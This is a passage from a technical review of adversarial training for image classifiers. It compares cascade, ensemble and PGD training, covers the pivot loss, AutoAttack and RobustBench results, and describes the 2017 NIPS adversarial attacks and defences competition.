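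The distance term does not use the true label, so it rewards the network for treating the two versions alike even if it misclassifies both. Na and colleagues call this low-level similarity learning because the two images differ only at the level of pixels. They also applied the term to earlier layers, assuming that a network could discard small pixel changes there, but it worked best just before the softmax function.

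The term has two forms. The bidirectional loss moves both embeddings towards each other. The pivot loss moves only the adversarial embedding towards the clean one, so backpropagation skips the clean embedding when it computes this term's gradient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-class network gives a clean image the embedding (3, 1) and its adversarial version (1, 2). The first number is the score of the true class, so the attack succeeds. The squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. If one update could move the embeddings directly, by a tenth of the gradient of this distance, the result would be:

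| | Clean embedding | Adversarial embedding | Clean margin | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Bidirectional loss | (2.6, 1.2) | (1.4, 1.8) | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Pivot loss | (3, 1) | (1.4, 1.8) | 2.0 | −0.4 |

Both forms of the loss improve the adversarial prediction equally, but the bidirectional form also makes the clean prediction less certain. The difference is smaller in a real network because both embeddings come from the same weights, so an update that moves the adversarial embedding usually shifts clean embeddings as well.

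In tests on 20-layer networks, raising the weight λ₂ increased accuracy on iterative images but lowered it on clean ones, and values above 0.3 made training diverge. Na and colleagues attribute this to the distance term also shrinking the embeddings. Halving every embedding cuts the squared distances to a quarter without changing any prediction, so the network can lower this term without becoming more robust. The cross-entropy loss counteracts the shrinking because it decreases as margins grow, but if λ₂ is too high, the embeddings of different classes overlap.

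The main experiments use a λ₂ of 0.0001. If all 64 pairs in a mini-batch were as far apart as the pair in the example, the term would add 0.0001 × 64 × 5 = 0.032 to the loss. With a λ₂ of 0.3, it would add 96. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. The paper recommends very high values of λ₂ only where strong attacks are likely.

The additional loss worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 when used with one-step training alone. All the networks in the next table have 20 layers, and its last three columns give accuracy under I-FGSM.

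| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2 levels | CIFAR-10, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| One-step | 60.2% | 50.6% | 9.8% |
| One-step, bidirectional loss | 88.5% | 52.0% | 11.2% |
| One-step, pivot loss | 88.9% | 52.0% | 11.3% |

The bidirectional and pivot forms of the loss gave almost the same results, and the later experiments use the pivot form. It raised accuracy by 28.7 points on MNIST but by only about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Na and colleagues conclude that the loss alone is not enough for complex colour images, and combine it with perturbations from other networks.

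### White-box results with 110 layers

The main comparison covers six 110-layer networks. The ensemble-trained networks used Step-LL examples from themselves and from two undefended networks, one with 20 layers and one with 110. Both cascade networks used the same set of stored images, computed on the one-step network with pivot loss.

Na and colleagues tested the networks with FGSM, I-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error by minimising a sum of two parts. One part becomes negative once the network misclassifies the image, and the other penalises every pixel change beyond a threshold. They tried 175 combinations of threshold and weighting, with up to 2,000 steps for each. One image could therefore take 350,000 steps, so they could test only 100 images, ten from each class. The attack counts as failing on an image at a given budget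 if the smallest successful perturbation it found exceeds that budget.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 2 levels | FGSM, 16 levels | I-FGSM, 2 levels | I-FGSM, 4 levels | Carlini-Wagner survivors, 2 levels | Carlini-Wagner survivors, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 25 | 4 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 84.1% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% | 24 | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 20 | 5 |
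| One-step, pivot loss | 92.3% | 81.6% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 32 | 7 |
| Ensemble, pivot loss | 91.3% | 77.6% | 54.5% | 66.8% | 38.3% | 38 | 16 |
| Cascade, pivot loss | 91.5% | 82.4% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 27 | 15 |

Cascade training has the highest accuracy against I-FGSM at 4 levels, both with and without the pivot loss. It scores 24.2 points higher than one-step training without the pivot loss and 21.6 points higher with it. The pivot loss adds 11.7 points to one-step training, 17.2 to ensemble training and 9.1 to cascade training. Clean accuracy falls by at most one point.

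The networks rank differently under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without the pivot loss, five images survive at 4 levels with cascade training, one more than with one-step training, but only 20 survive at 2 levels, five fewer than with one-step training. Adding the pivot loss raises the number of survivors at 4 levels from 6 to 16 for ensemble training and from 5 to 15 for the cascade, so it helps more here than the stored iterative images do. The ensemble-trained network with pivot loss has the most survivors at both budgets.

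With only 100 images, most of these differences are uncertain. If 5 images survive, the true survival rate could plausibly be about 2% to 11%, and if 15 survive, about 9% to 24%. The differences between 15 and 16, or between 4 and 7, could therefore be due to chance. The gain from adding the pivot loss to ensemble or cascade training is probably real, though each setting has only one trained network.

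Accuracy under I-FGSM also overstates robustness here. At a budget of 4 levels, I-FGSM takes only five steps from the clean image. The cascade alone has 33.4% accuracy under I-FGSM but withstands the longer Carlini-Wagner attack on only five of 100 images. With pivot loss, the figures are 42.5% and 15 of 100 images. The cascade may also have an advantage against I-FGSM because it was trained on I-FGSM images made with the same step size and number of steps. Na and colleagues describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as fully unknown to their networks.

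At 16 levels, accuracy under FGSM drops from 95.2% with one-step training to 66.7% with the cascade and 69.1% with the cascade and pivot loss. The abstract describes this as decreased robustness against one-step attacks. The drop may overstate the loss of robustness, because 95.2% is higher than the clean accuracy of 92.3% and so reflects label leaking. One-step training also gives higher FGSM accuracy at 16 levels than at 2, the same sign of masking as in the 2016 results. In the cascade and ensemble networks, accuracy falls as the budget grows, so their own gradients have probably become more useful to an attacker, as happened with ensemble training on ImageNet.

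The pivot loss alone does not produce this change. With one-step training and pivot loss, FGSM accuracy still rises from 81.6% at 2 levels to 91.6% at 16. Na and colleagues argue that adversarial training differs from gradient masking because the gradient remains available and is only distorted along the attack direction, but such distortion is gradient masking by the usual definition.

The white-box comparison does not show which part of cascade training helps. The cascade's extra images differ from those of ensemble training both in being iterative and in coming from a defended network. Training a network on iterative images from an undefended source, or on one-step images from a defended one, would have separated the two effects. The pivot loss also indirectly influenced the cascade network trained without it, because the network that supplied its stored images was trained with that loss.

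### Transfer attacks and the circle of defended networks

The 20-layer experiment raised a general problem for defenders. If defended networks are the best sources for attacks on other defended networks, each new defence also gives attackers a better source. Na and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg problem" and say that cascade training breaks it.

The evidence comes from seven new 110-layer source networks, one undefended and one trained with each of the six methods. All seven started from different weights than the targets. The attack was I-FGSM at 16 levels, since FGSM did less damage. An appendix reports the same test with the roles reversed, using the six defended source networks as targets. For each test, the table gives each method's accuracy under the source that lowered it most.

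| Training of the target | Worst case, main test | Most damaging source | Worst case, roles reversed | Most damaging source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.9% | ensemble | 41.0% | ensemble, pivot loss |
| Ensemble | 54.7% | ensemble, pivot loss | 39.5% | ensemble |
| Cascade | 56.4% | undefended | 39.0% | ensemble, pivot loss |
| One-step, pivot loss | 39.6% | ensemble | 44.3% | ensemble, pivot loss |
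| Ensemble, pivot loss | 67.7% | ensemble | 45.5% | ensemble, pivot loss |
| Cascade, pivot loss | 63.9% | ensemble | 40.9% | ensemble, pivot loss |

In the main test, cascade and ensemble training both roughly double the worst-case accuracy of one-step training, and the pivot loss improves all three. The claim about the circle is based on the result for cascade training without pivot loss. Attacks from the undefended network reduce that model's accuracy the most, to 56.4%, while its accuracy against attacks from every defended source is at least 61.1%.

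The reversed test contradicts this, since defended networks are again the best sources for attacking a defended network. The most damaging source for the cascade network is an ensemble-trained network with pivot loss, which reduces its accuracy to 39.0%. Another cascade network reduces it to 46.5%, an ensemble-trained one to 61.5%, and the undefended network to 62.1%.

Part of the main result also reflects a weakness of the cascade. It is 14 to 18 points less accurate than one-step training against iterative images from an undefended network, the source that an attacker can obtain most easily. Accuracy on these images is 56.4% with cascade training and 70.5% with one-step training. In the reversed test, the figures are 62.1% and 80.5%. Na and colleagues suggest using several source networks for the cascade, including undefended ones, but did not try it. The pivot loss raises the cascade's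 accuracy against the undefended source to about 72% in both tests.

The reversed test also makes the ranking of the methods much less certain. The worst-case figures range from 27.9% to 67.7% in the main test, but only from 39.0% to 45.5% with the roles reversed. The cascade with pivot loss drops from 63.9% to 40.9%, slightly below one-step training. According to the appendix, combining the pivot loss with either cascade or ensemble training gives a better worst case than the other methods, but its figures support this only for ensemble training. The averages over the two tests are 56.6% for ensemble training with pivot loss, 52.4% for the cascade with pivot loss, 47.7% for the cascade alone, 47.1% for ensemble training alone and 34.5% for one-step training. Two networks per method are too few to rank the middle three.

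Attacks transferred from ensemble-trained networks do the most damage in all but one row of the main test and in every row of the reversed test. Na and colleagues suggest that training on the varied perturbations in ensemble training makes the perturbations generated from the resulting network more general. A test that used only undefended sources, as the 20 transfer attacks on ImageNet did, would have missed the strongest attacks here.

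Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar circle in larger and newer networks. They used ImageNet, a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and a mix of convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The defended networks were trained with free adversarial training, a version of multi-step training that needs less computation because it reuses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The attack was an iterative method designed to transfer well between architectures. The table gives the average accuracy over 32 pairs of source and target networks, each tested on 2,000 images.

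| Source | Defended target | Undefended target |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made on defended networks again did far more damage to defended targets than attacks made on undefended networks. Unlike in the 20-layer experiment on CIFAR-10, they also did more damage to undefended targets. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, giving them a shared weakness. They trained their networks on stronger examples than those from Step-LL, so their results show that the problem extends beyond one-step training, but they did not test cascade adversarial training.

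### Adversarial model cascades

Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, extended the cascade to a longer chain of models. Each stage adds one new attack, in the order FGSM, virtual adversarial perturbations, elastic perturbations and PGD.

Each model starts from the final weights of the one before it and continues training, whereas the cascade of Na and colleagues restarts from the source's initial weights. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues report dismal results without this transfer of weights. At each stage, 80% of the adversarial images come from the new attack and 20% from earlier ones, because the model otherwise loses its resistance to the earlier attacks. The version designed against white-box attacks computes these images on the model being trained, while the version against black-box attacks is closer to the original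 cascade and computes them on a separate model that imitates the target's predictions.

On CIFAR-10, the final model of the white-box chain had lower error under each of the four attacks than a model trained on that attack alone, by an average of 2.65 points. Under PGD, the error fell only from 63.5% to 62.5%. This test used a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, which is six times the budget in the 110-layer experiments, but the attack took only five steps. The two cascades' results are therefore not directly comparable.

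When the team doubled both the budget and the number of PGD steps, the error rose to 97.6%. A budget of about 51 levels is very large for photographs, so this result mainly shows that the defence does not extend far beyond its training budget. In the black-box version, the chain reduced PGD error on CIFAR-10 from 44.6% for an undefended model to 41.3%. The longer chain gave one model reasonable resistance to several attacks but added little against PGD.

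### Outside tests of the original cascade

No one appears to have independently retrained the cascade of Na and colleagues, or to have used it in work from 2025 or 2026. Athalye and colleagues did test the defence, and could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, which they give as 16% at a budget of about 4 pixel levels. That is far below the accuracy of PGD training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019) obtained a much lower figure in *NATTACK*, using a cascade model from the original work. Their attack does not need the network's weights or gradients. It searches for a probability distribution over the permitted box around an image, such that a random draw is likely to fool the network. In each round, the attacker submits a few hundred draws to the network, reads the class scores, and shifts the distribution towards the draws that came closest to causing an error. The standard setting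 allows 600 rounds of 300 draws, or 180,000 queries per image.

At a perturbation size of about 4 levels, this attack succeeded on 97.7% of the images that the cascade model classified correctly. The model's clean accuracy was 75.6%, so its robust accuracy was about 1.7%. An older black-box attack, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, succeeded on 96.1%. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 85.0% for the white-box evaluation by Athalye and colleagues.

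The higher black-box success rate suggests that the white-box search missed many adversarial examples. However, the tested copy's clean accuracy of 75.6% weakens the comparison, because Na and colleagues report 91.5% for the cascade with pivot loss. The copy, or the way its images were prepared, must have differed from the published experiment. If the result carries over to the published network, even the count of 15 images that survived the Carlini-Wagner attack overstates its robustness.

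## Multi-step examples in every mini-batch compared with the cascade

The cascade runs its iterative attack once, on a finished source network, and stores the images. PGD training runs a multi-step attack for every mini-batch, using the current weights of the network being trained. This takes more computation but produces much more robust networks.

### How PGD training works

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels. Each mini-batch goes through five steps:

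1. Draw a set of images and their labels.
2. Move every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved images, and move each pixel value 2 levels in the direction of its gradient's sign. Clip any total change beyond 8 levels.
4. Repeat the third step until the attack has taken seven gradient steps.
5. Update the weights once, using only the final images with their correct labels.

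Seven steps can move a pixel value by 14 levels, and the permitted range is 16 levels wide, so the value can reach either edge from almost any start. The attack runs once per image in each mini-batch. Restarts would add little, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

PGD's random starts make the degenerate solution of one-step training harder to reach. In the invented example with a single attack direction, FGSM always moved to an image that the network classified easily. PGD from a random start reaches the damaging image about half the time, so training would include that image in about half of the epochs.

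The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although new weights would lead to a different perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the perturbation maximises the loss, the gradient computed at that perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

Suppose a model has one weight θ = 0.5, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ + δ)². The worst case is δ = 1. The table shows the effect of an update that moves θ by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the loss at the δ the attack found.

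| Attack | δ found | Loss there | New θ | Worst-case loss before | Worst-case loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 2.25 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 1.96 |
| Weak | −1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.56 |

Training on the weak attack's output makes the model less robust, even though it lowers the loss that the training measures.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

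The method also needs a large network. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a standard residual network with layers made ten times wider. On MNIST, very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The wide network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The next table gives its accuracy at a budget of 8 levels. The last attack in the table is PGD with a loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack instead of the cross-entropy loss.

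| Attack | White-box | Transferred from a second PGD-trained copy | Transferred from an undefended copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not reported |

These results show none of the signs of gradient masking seen after one-step training. Iterative attacks are more effective than FGSM, and white-box attacks are more effective than transferred ones.

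Defended networks are still the best sources for attacks on each other after PGD training. Adversarial images from the undefended copy barely lower accuracy from its clean level, while those from the second defended copy lower it by up to 23.1 points. Even so, the network is more accurate under the strongest transfer attack than under any of the white-box attacks.

### Counting gradient passes

A gradient pass here means one forward and one backward pass for one image. PGD training with seven attack steps takes eight gradient passes per image, seven for the attack and one for the weight update. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* gives a similar rule of thumb, which multiplies ordinary training time by the number of attack steps.

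Suppose every method trains for 94,000 updates with 128 images per update, as in the cascade experiments on CIFAR-10. One-step, ensemble and cascade training perturb half of the images, while PGD training perturbs all of them. The ensemble has two fixed sources with stored gradients. The cascade takes half of its adversarial images from the stored set.

| Training method | Passes per mini-batch | Preparation | Final training run | Total |
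|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128 | none | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| One-step | 192 | none | 18.0 million | 18.0 million |
| Ensemble | 149 | 24.2 million | 14.0 million | 38.2 million |
| Cascade | 160 | 26.5 million | 15.0 million | 41.6 million |
| PGD, seven steps | 1,024 | none | 96.3 million | 96.3 million |

Most of the preparation for the ensemble is training its two undefended source networks, which a developer can skip if suitable networks are already available. Preparing the cascade takes 18.0 million passes to train the source network and 8.5 million to make the stored images.

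PGD training therefore takes 2.3 times as many passes as training the first cascade network. Each further cascade network can reuse the stored images and needs 15.0 million passes, less than a sixth of the PGD total. The count does not account for differences in network size or any random cropping of the images.

### The 2018 reassessment

Athalye and colleagues tested PGD training and the cascade in their review of nine defences at ICLR 2018. On CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set, using between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps as needed. Only PGD training and the cascade did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and they could not disprove the accuracy claimed for either defence.

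The claims were very different. At a budget of 0.015, or about 4 levels, the review gives the cascade an accuracy of 16% in its text and 15% in its table, and gives PGD training more than 70%. At about 8 levels, its table still lists 47% for PGD training.

The review does not explain the two cascade figures. In the cascade paper's own test, 15 of 100 images survived the Carlini-Wagner attack with cascade training and pivot loss, and 16 survived with ensemble training and pivot loss. The review's two figures match these counts, so the one in its text may come from the ensemble row by mistake.

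An evaluation can be accurate even when the defence it describes is weak. An undefended network with a reported robust accuracy of 0% would also pass the review's test. Athalye and colleagues attribute the cascade's low figure to a strong attack that was performed correctly.

Thermometer encoding, another defence in the review, is the opposite case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so the attacker has no usable derivative. Its reported accuracy, when combined with adversarial training, was 80% against pixel changes of about 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of PGD training alone.

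The comparison between the cascade and PGD training is not controlled. The cascade used a 110-layer network and kept 91.5% clean accuracy, while PGD training used a much wider network and kept 87.3%. Some of the gap may come from size, since wider networks resist PGD better. But RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists a 20-layer residual network with 34.95% accuracy at 8 levels. A fairly small network can therefore do much better than the cascade at twice the budget, though its clean accuracy is only 78.91%.

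The review left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for it, which a successful white-box attack would not have contradicted. They had already reported that such attacks succeed, so the method's absence from the list of broken defences is not evidence of white-box robustness.

### ImageNet after the failed attempt of 2016

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues could not make an ImageNet network robust by training on iterative examples. Their attack started from the clean image. Kannan's team returned to Inception v3 with a random start, which makes the attack stronger, and trained with the following equipment and settings:

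- 53 workers with one GPU each, of which 50 supplied gradients and three served as backups
- 17 further servers to hold the weights
- 32 images per worker, or 1,600 images per update
- about six days of training until convergence

The workers updated the weights together. When each worker sent its gradients independently, some gradients came from outdated weights, and training converged poorly.

The next table gives the lowest accuracy under a range of white-box attacks. Each attack targeted a specific wrong class, with a budget of up to 16 levels and at most ten steps.

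| Training of Inception v3 | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| One-step, from 2016 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| PGD with logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

The larger scale let PGD training converge, but PGD training alone improved on the 2016 network by only 2.4 points, possibly because Kannan's team trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille later found this mixture harmful.

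Most of the gain came from adversarial logit pairing, which pulls together the class scores of clean and adversarial images. The cascade's bidirectional loss does much the same, but logit pairing uses new PGD examples for each mini-batch. Its penalty was also much heavier. On MNIST, it had a weight of 1 on the average distance between pairs, while the cascade's weight of 0.0001 on the sum over 64 pairs is equivalent to 0.0064 on the average.

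The 27.9% is probably a loose upper bound, because the attack used only ten steps, whereas the feature-denoising network of the same year was tested with 2,000. The team's control experiments give another reason for doubt. Pairing the scores of two random clean images, usually from different classes, also gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, even though such pairs contain no information about adversarial perturbations.

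The team suspected that random pairing worked by keeping the scores small, so they tried penalising large scores directly. On MNIST, this worked better than random pairing. Smaller scores can make it harder for an attack to find adversarial examples without removing them, so part of the gain from adversarial pairing may come from a weaker attack.

### Large mini-batches and weaker examples

Mini-batch size can affect the attack as well as the weight update. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, traced this to the common practice of averaging the loss over all images in the batch. If each image affects only its own term in the average, averaging divides the gradient at that image by the batch size.

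With 128 images, a gradient entry of 0.000001 becomes about 0.000000008. This value is too small for a 16-bit number to represent, so it rounds to zero and the attack does not move that pixel. In exact arithmetic, the smaller gradient would not matter, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry or the direction of the whole gradient. The effect therefore depends on the number format and on how the software handles very small gradients.

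Redgrave and Crum tested one-step attacks and 32-step PGD on four undefended ImageNet networks, using 10,000 images and batch sizes from 1 to 128. The largest drop in success rate came with PGD on Inception v3 under an ℓ₂ limit, which restricts the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest pixel change. The attack succeeded on 94.54% of images when it processed them one at a time, but on 85.47% in batches of 128.

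The effect was smaller under the ℓ∞ limit that adversarial training usually uses. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect, which supports the proposed mechanism. Attacks in 16-bit arithmetic were weaker at every batch size, but on large batches, 16-bit attacks with summed losses often outperformed 32-bit attacks with averaged losses.

Redgrave and Crum suggest that weak examples could also reduce the robustness of networks trained on them, but they did not train any networks to check. They expect the remedy, summing the loss, to be harder to apply in training because it would require new settings for the weight update. However, a developer can use the sum to compute perturbations and the average to update the weights, because these are separate gradient computations.

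### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Many of the disagreements described so far arose because each team chose its own attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which reduces this freedom by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

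The two APGD versions maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but it raises the model's probability for the true class from 87% to almost exactly 100%, which makes the cross-entropy gradient too small to use. A defence can therefore weaken a cross-entropy attack by rescaling its scores, but this does not affect DLR.

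The choice of loss still matters for recent models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with synthetic images. Its accuracy was 73.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 71.61% with DLR. Attacks aimed at several wrong classes in turn lowered it to 70.73%, and combining these with a new version of APGD lowered it to 70.65%. RobustBench lists 70.69% for the corresponding model, so the newer attack barely changed the result.

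RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, as listed in April 2026. In names such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number gives the depth and the second the widening factor.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Synthetic training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 300 million |
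| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% | 50 million |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.31% | 20 million |
| WideResNet-34-20 with data filtering | 86.10% | 58.09% | 58.09% | none |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% | none |

The best robust accuracy is 73.71%, nearly 30 points above the original PGD training, and the leading model is also more accurate on clean images. The highest robust accuracy without synthetic or other extra images is 58.09%, so much of the later progress coincides with more data and larger networks. The leaderboard does not separate the effect of data from that of network size. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the leaderboard may omit newer methods.

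MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, shows why the leaderboard has a separate column for the best known attack. It appears to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%. Testers then used Athalye and colleagues' method for attacking operations without a useful derivative, which substitutes a smoother function when computing the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse.

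For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a budget of 4 levels, and *VanillaBench* counts 30 robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested several of them on 1,000 validation images:

| Model on RobustBench | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.9 million | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 103.8 million | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
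| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 million | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem, 2023 | 50.3 million | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

The retest left out several models, including large ones with MeanSparse, so the 53.6% is not the ImageNet record. With 1,000 images, the difference between the last two models is well within sampling error. AutoAttack gives figures 2.5 to 3.7 points lower than 100-step PGD for the four models, so even a fairly long PGD attack can overstate robustness.

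The ConvNeXt-S model comes from Singh, Croce and Hein, who developed an ImageNet training method that works across architectures. Their method starts from a pre-trained network, varies the training images heavily, and computes adversarial examples with two steps of APGD. This requires three gradient passes per image, compared with eight for the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues. The network also passes the image through several convolutional layers first instead of cutting it directly into patches, which improved robustness to perturbation types not used in training.

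*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies computing attacks during training as the main obstacle to using larger models and datasets. Cascade and ensemble training reduce this computation, yet no title or note on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard mentions either method. A few entries use ensembles, but only to combine classifiers at test time. The titles and notes do not fully describe every training procedure, so a listed model could still have been trained on perturbations from fixed networks.

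## The 2017 competition and later transfer attacks on the released models

Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only to transfer attacks, so the fair test of their networks is a transfer attack designed by someone else. The first large test of this kind was a competition Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference, in which independent teams supplied both the attacks and the defences. Since then, researchers have tested their new transfer attacks on the three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks, whose weights are public.

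### Rules and scoring

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe three tracks. Teams could submit a program that makes classifiers give any wrong label, a program that makes them give a particular wrong label, or a classifier that resists both. Attackers could not query the defences. The final round, in October 2017, had four steps:

1. The organisers split 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels at random for each batch.
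2. Each attack received a batch and its budget, and had 500 seconds to return the perturbed images.
3. The organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget.
4. Every defence classified every perturbed image.

The ranking used a defence's average accuracy over all attacks. After the competition, the organisers also computed its accuracy under the single worst attack:

average = (1 / |A|N) · Σₐ Σₖ [the defence classifies a(xₖ) correctly]

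worst case = (1 / N) · minₐ Σₖ [the defence classifies a(xₖ) correctly]

A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, a(xₖ) is the version of image k that attack a produces, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Teams entered 107 defences and 156 attacks, 65 of which aimed at a particular wrong class. The rules excluded any attack that failed to process some of the images, and the published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted. Each attack therefore made up 1/145 of a defence's average, or 0.69 percentage points. A defence that failed on every image from one attack and on none from the others would average 99.3%, with a worst case of 0%.

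| Place | Defence | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL: denoisers in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim: random resizing and padding, then the released Inception ResNet v2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko: median filter, then several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes: random changes to the image, then the released Inception ResNet v2 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
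| 56 | The released Inception ResNet v2 alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's score fell to 11.8% under one attack, but this lowered its average by at most 0.6 points. Moraes's defence scored 53.6% in its worst case, 41.8 points higher, yet finished 23 places lower. The average is more useful if attackers choose their method without regard to the defence, but the worst case matters more if they know or guess the defence and choose a method that works on it. Neither measure covers an attacker who can pick the best of the 145 attacks for each image. Such an attacker would push even Moraes's 53.6% lower.

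The averages are also high because many of the attacks were weak at causing misclassification. Targeted attacks had to produce a particular class, which is harder than causing any error, and the best of them succeeded only 40.2% of the time. The perturbation budgets were smaller too, averaging 10 levels, whereas most of the ImageNet tests described so far used 16.

### The released model in the first and final rounds

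In the first development round, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences with 95.3%, ahead of a runner-up with 89.9%. The eventual winner also scored 95.3%, by coincidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the images were deliberately easy. The network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack, compared with 79.8% in its usual ImageNet test, so the first-round attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average. The organisers had collected new photographs, labelled them with a pre-trained classifier and checked the labels by hand, which probably favoured images that are easy to classify.

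Tramèr's team published the weights after that round. In the final, the same network's accuracy averaged 77.3% and fell to 1.9% under the worst attack. Contestants could now compute perturbations directly on the network. The winning attack did this using eight networks, including all three ensemble-trained ones. The 1.9% is therefore close to a white-box result, and ensemble training had never provided white-box robustness. The attacks had also improved from round to round, so the release of the weights may not fully explain the drop in average accuracy.

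One contestant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov of team erko, ran a test that does measure transfer. He computed perturbations of up to 16 levels on seven undefended networks together, using a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and recorded the error on networks outside that set:

| Target | Error |
|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | 80.6% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 41.3% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training, two sources | 38.1% |
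| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 23.8% |

All three adversarially trained networks did far better than the undefended one. But on the same architecture, ensemble training beat one-step training by only 3.1 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 images, so the difference would be about five images and could easily be due to chance.

### Defences built on the released model

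The second-placed team put two random operations in front of the released Inception ResNet v2. The defence resizes the image to a random side length between 310 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, placing the image at a random position. It also flips the image half the time and averages the predictions over 30 random draws. The 21 sizes allow 3,794 combinations of size and position, or 7,588 with flips. These operations need no new training and raised the average score from 77.3% to 92.4%.

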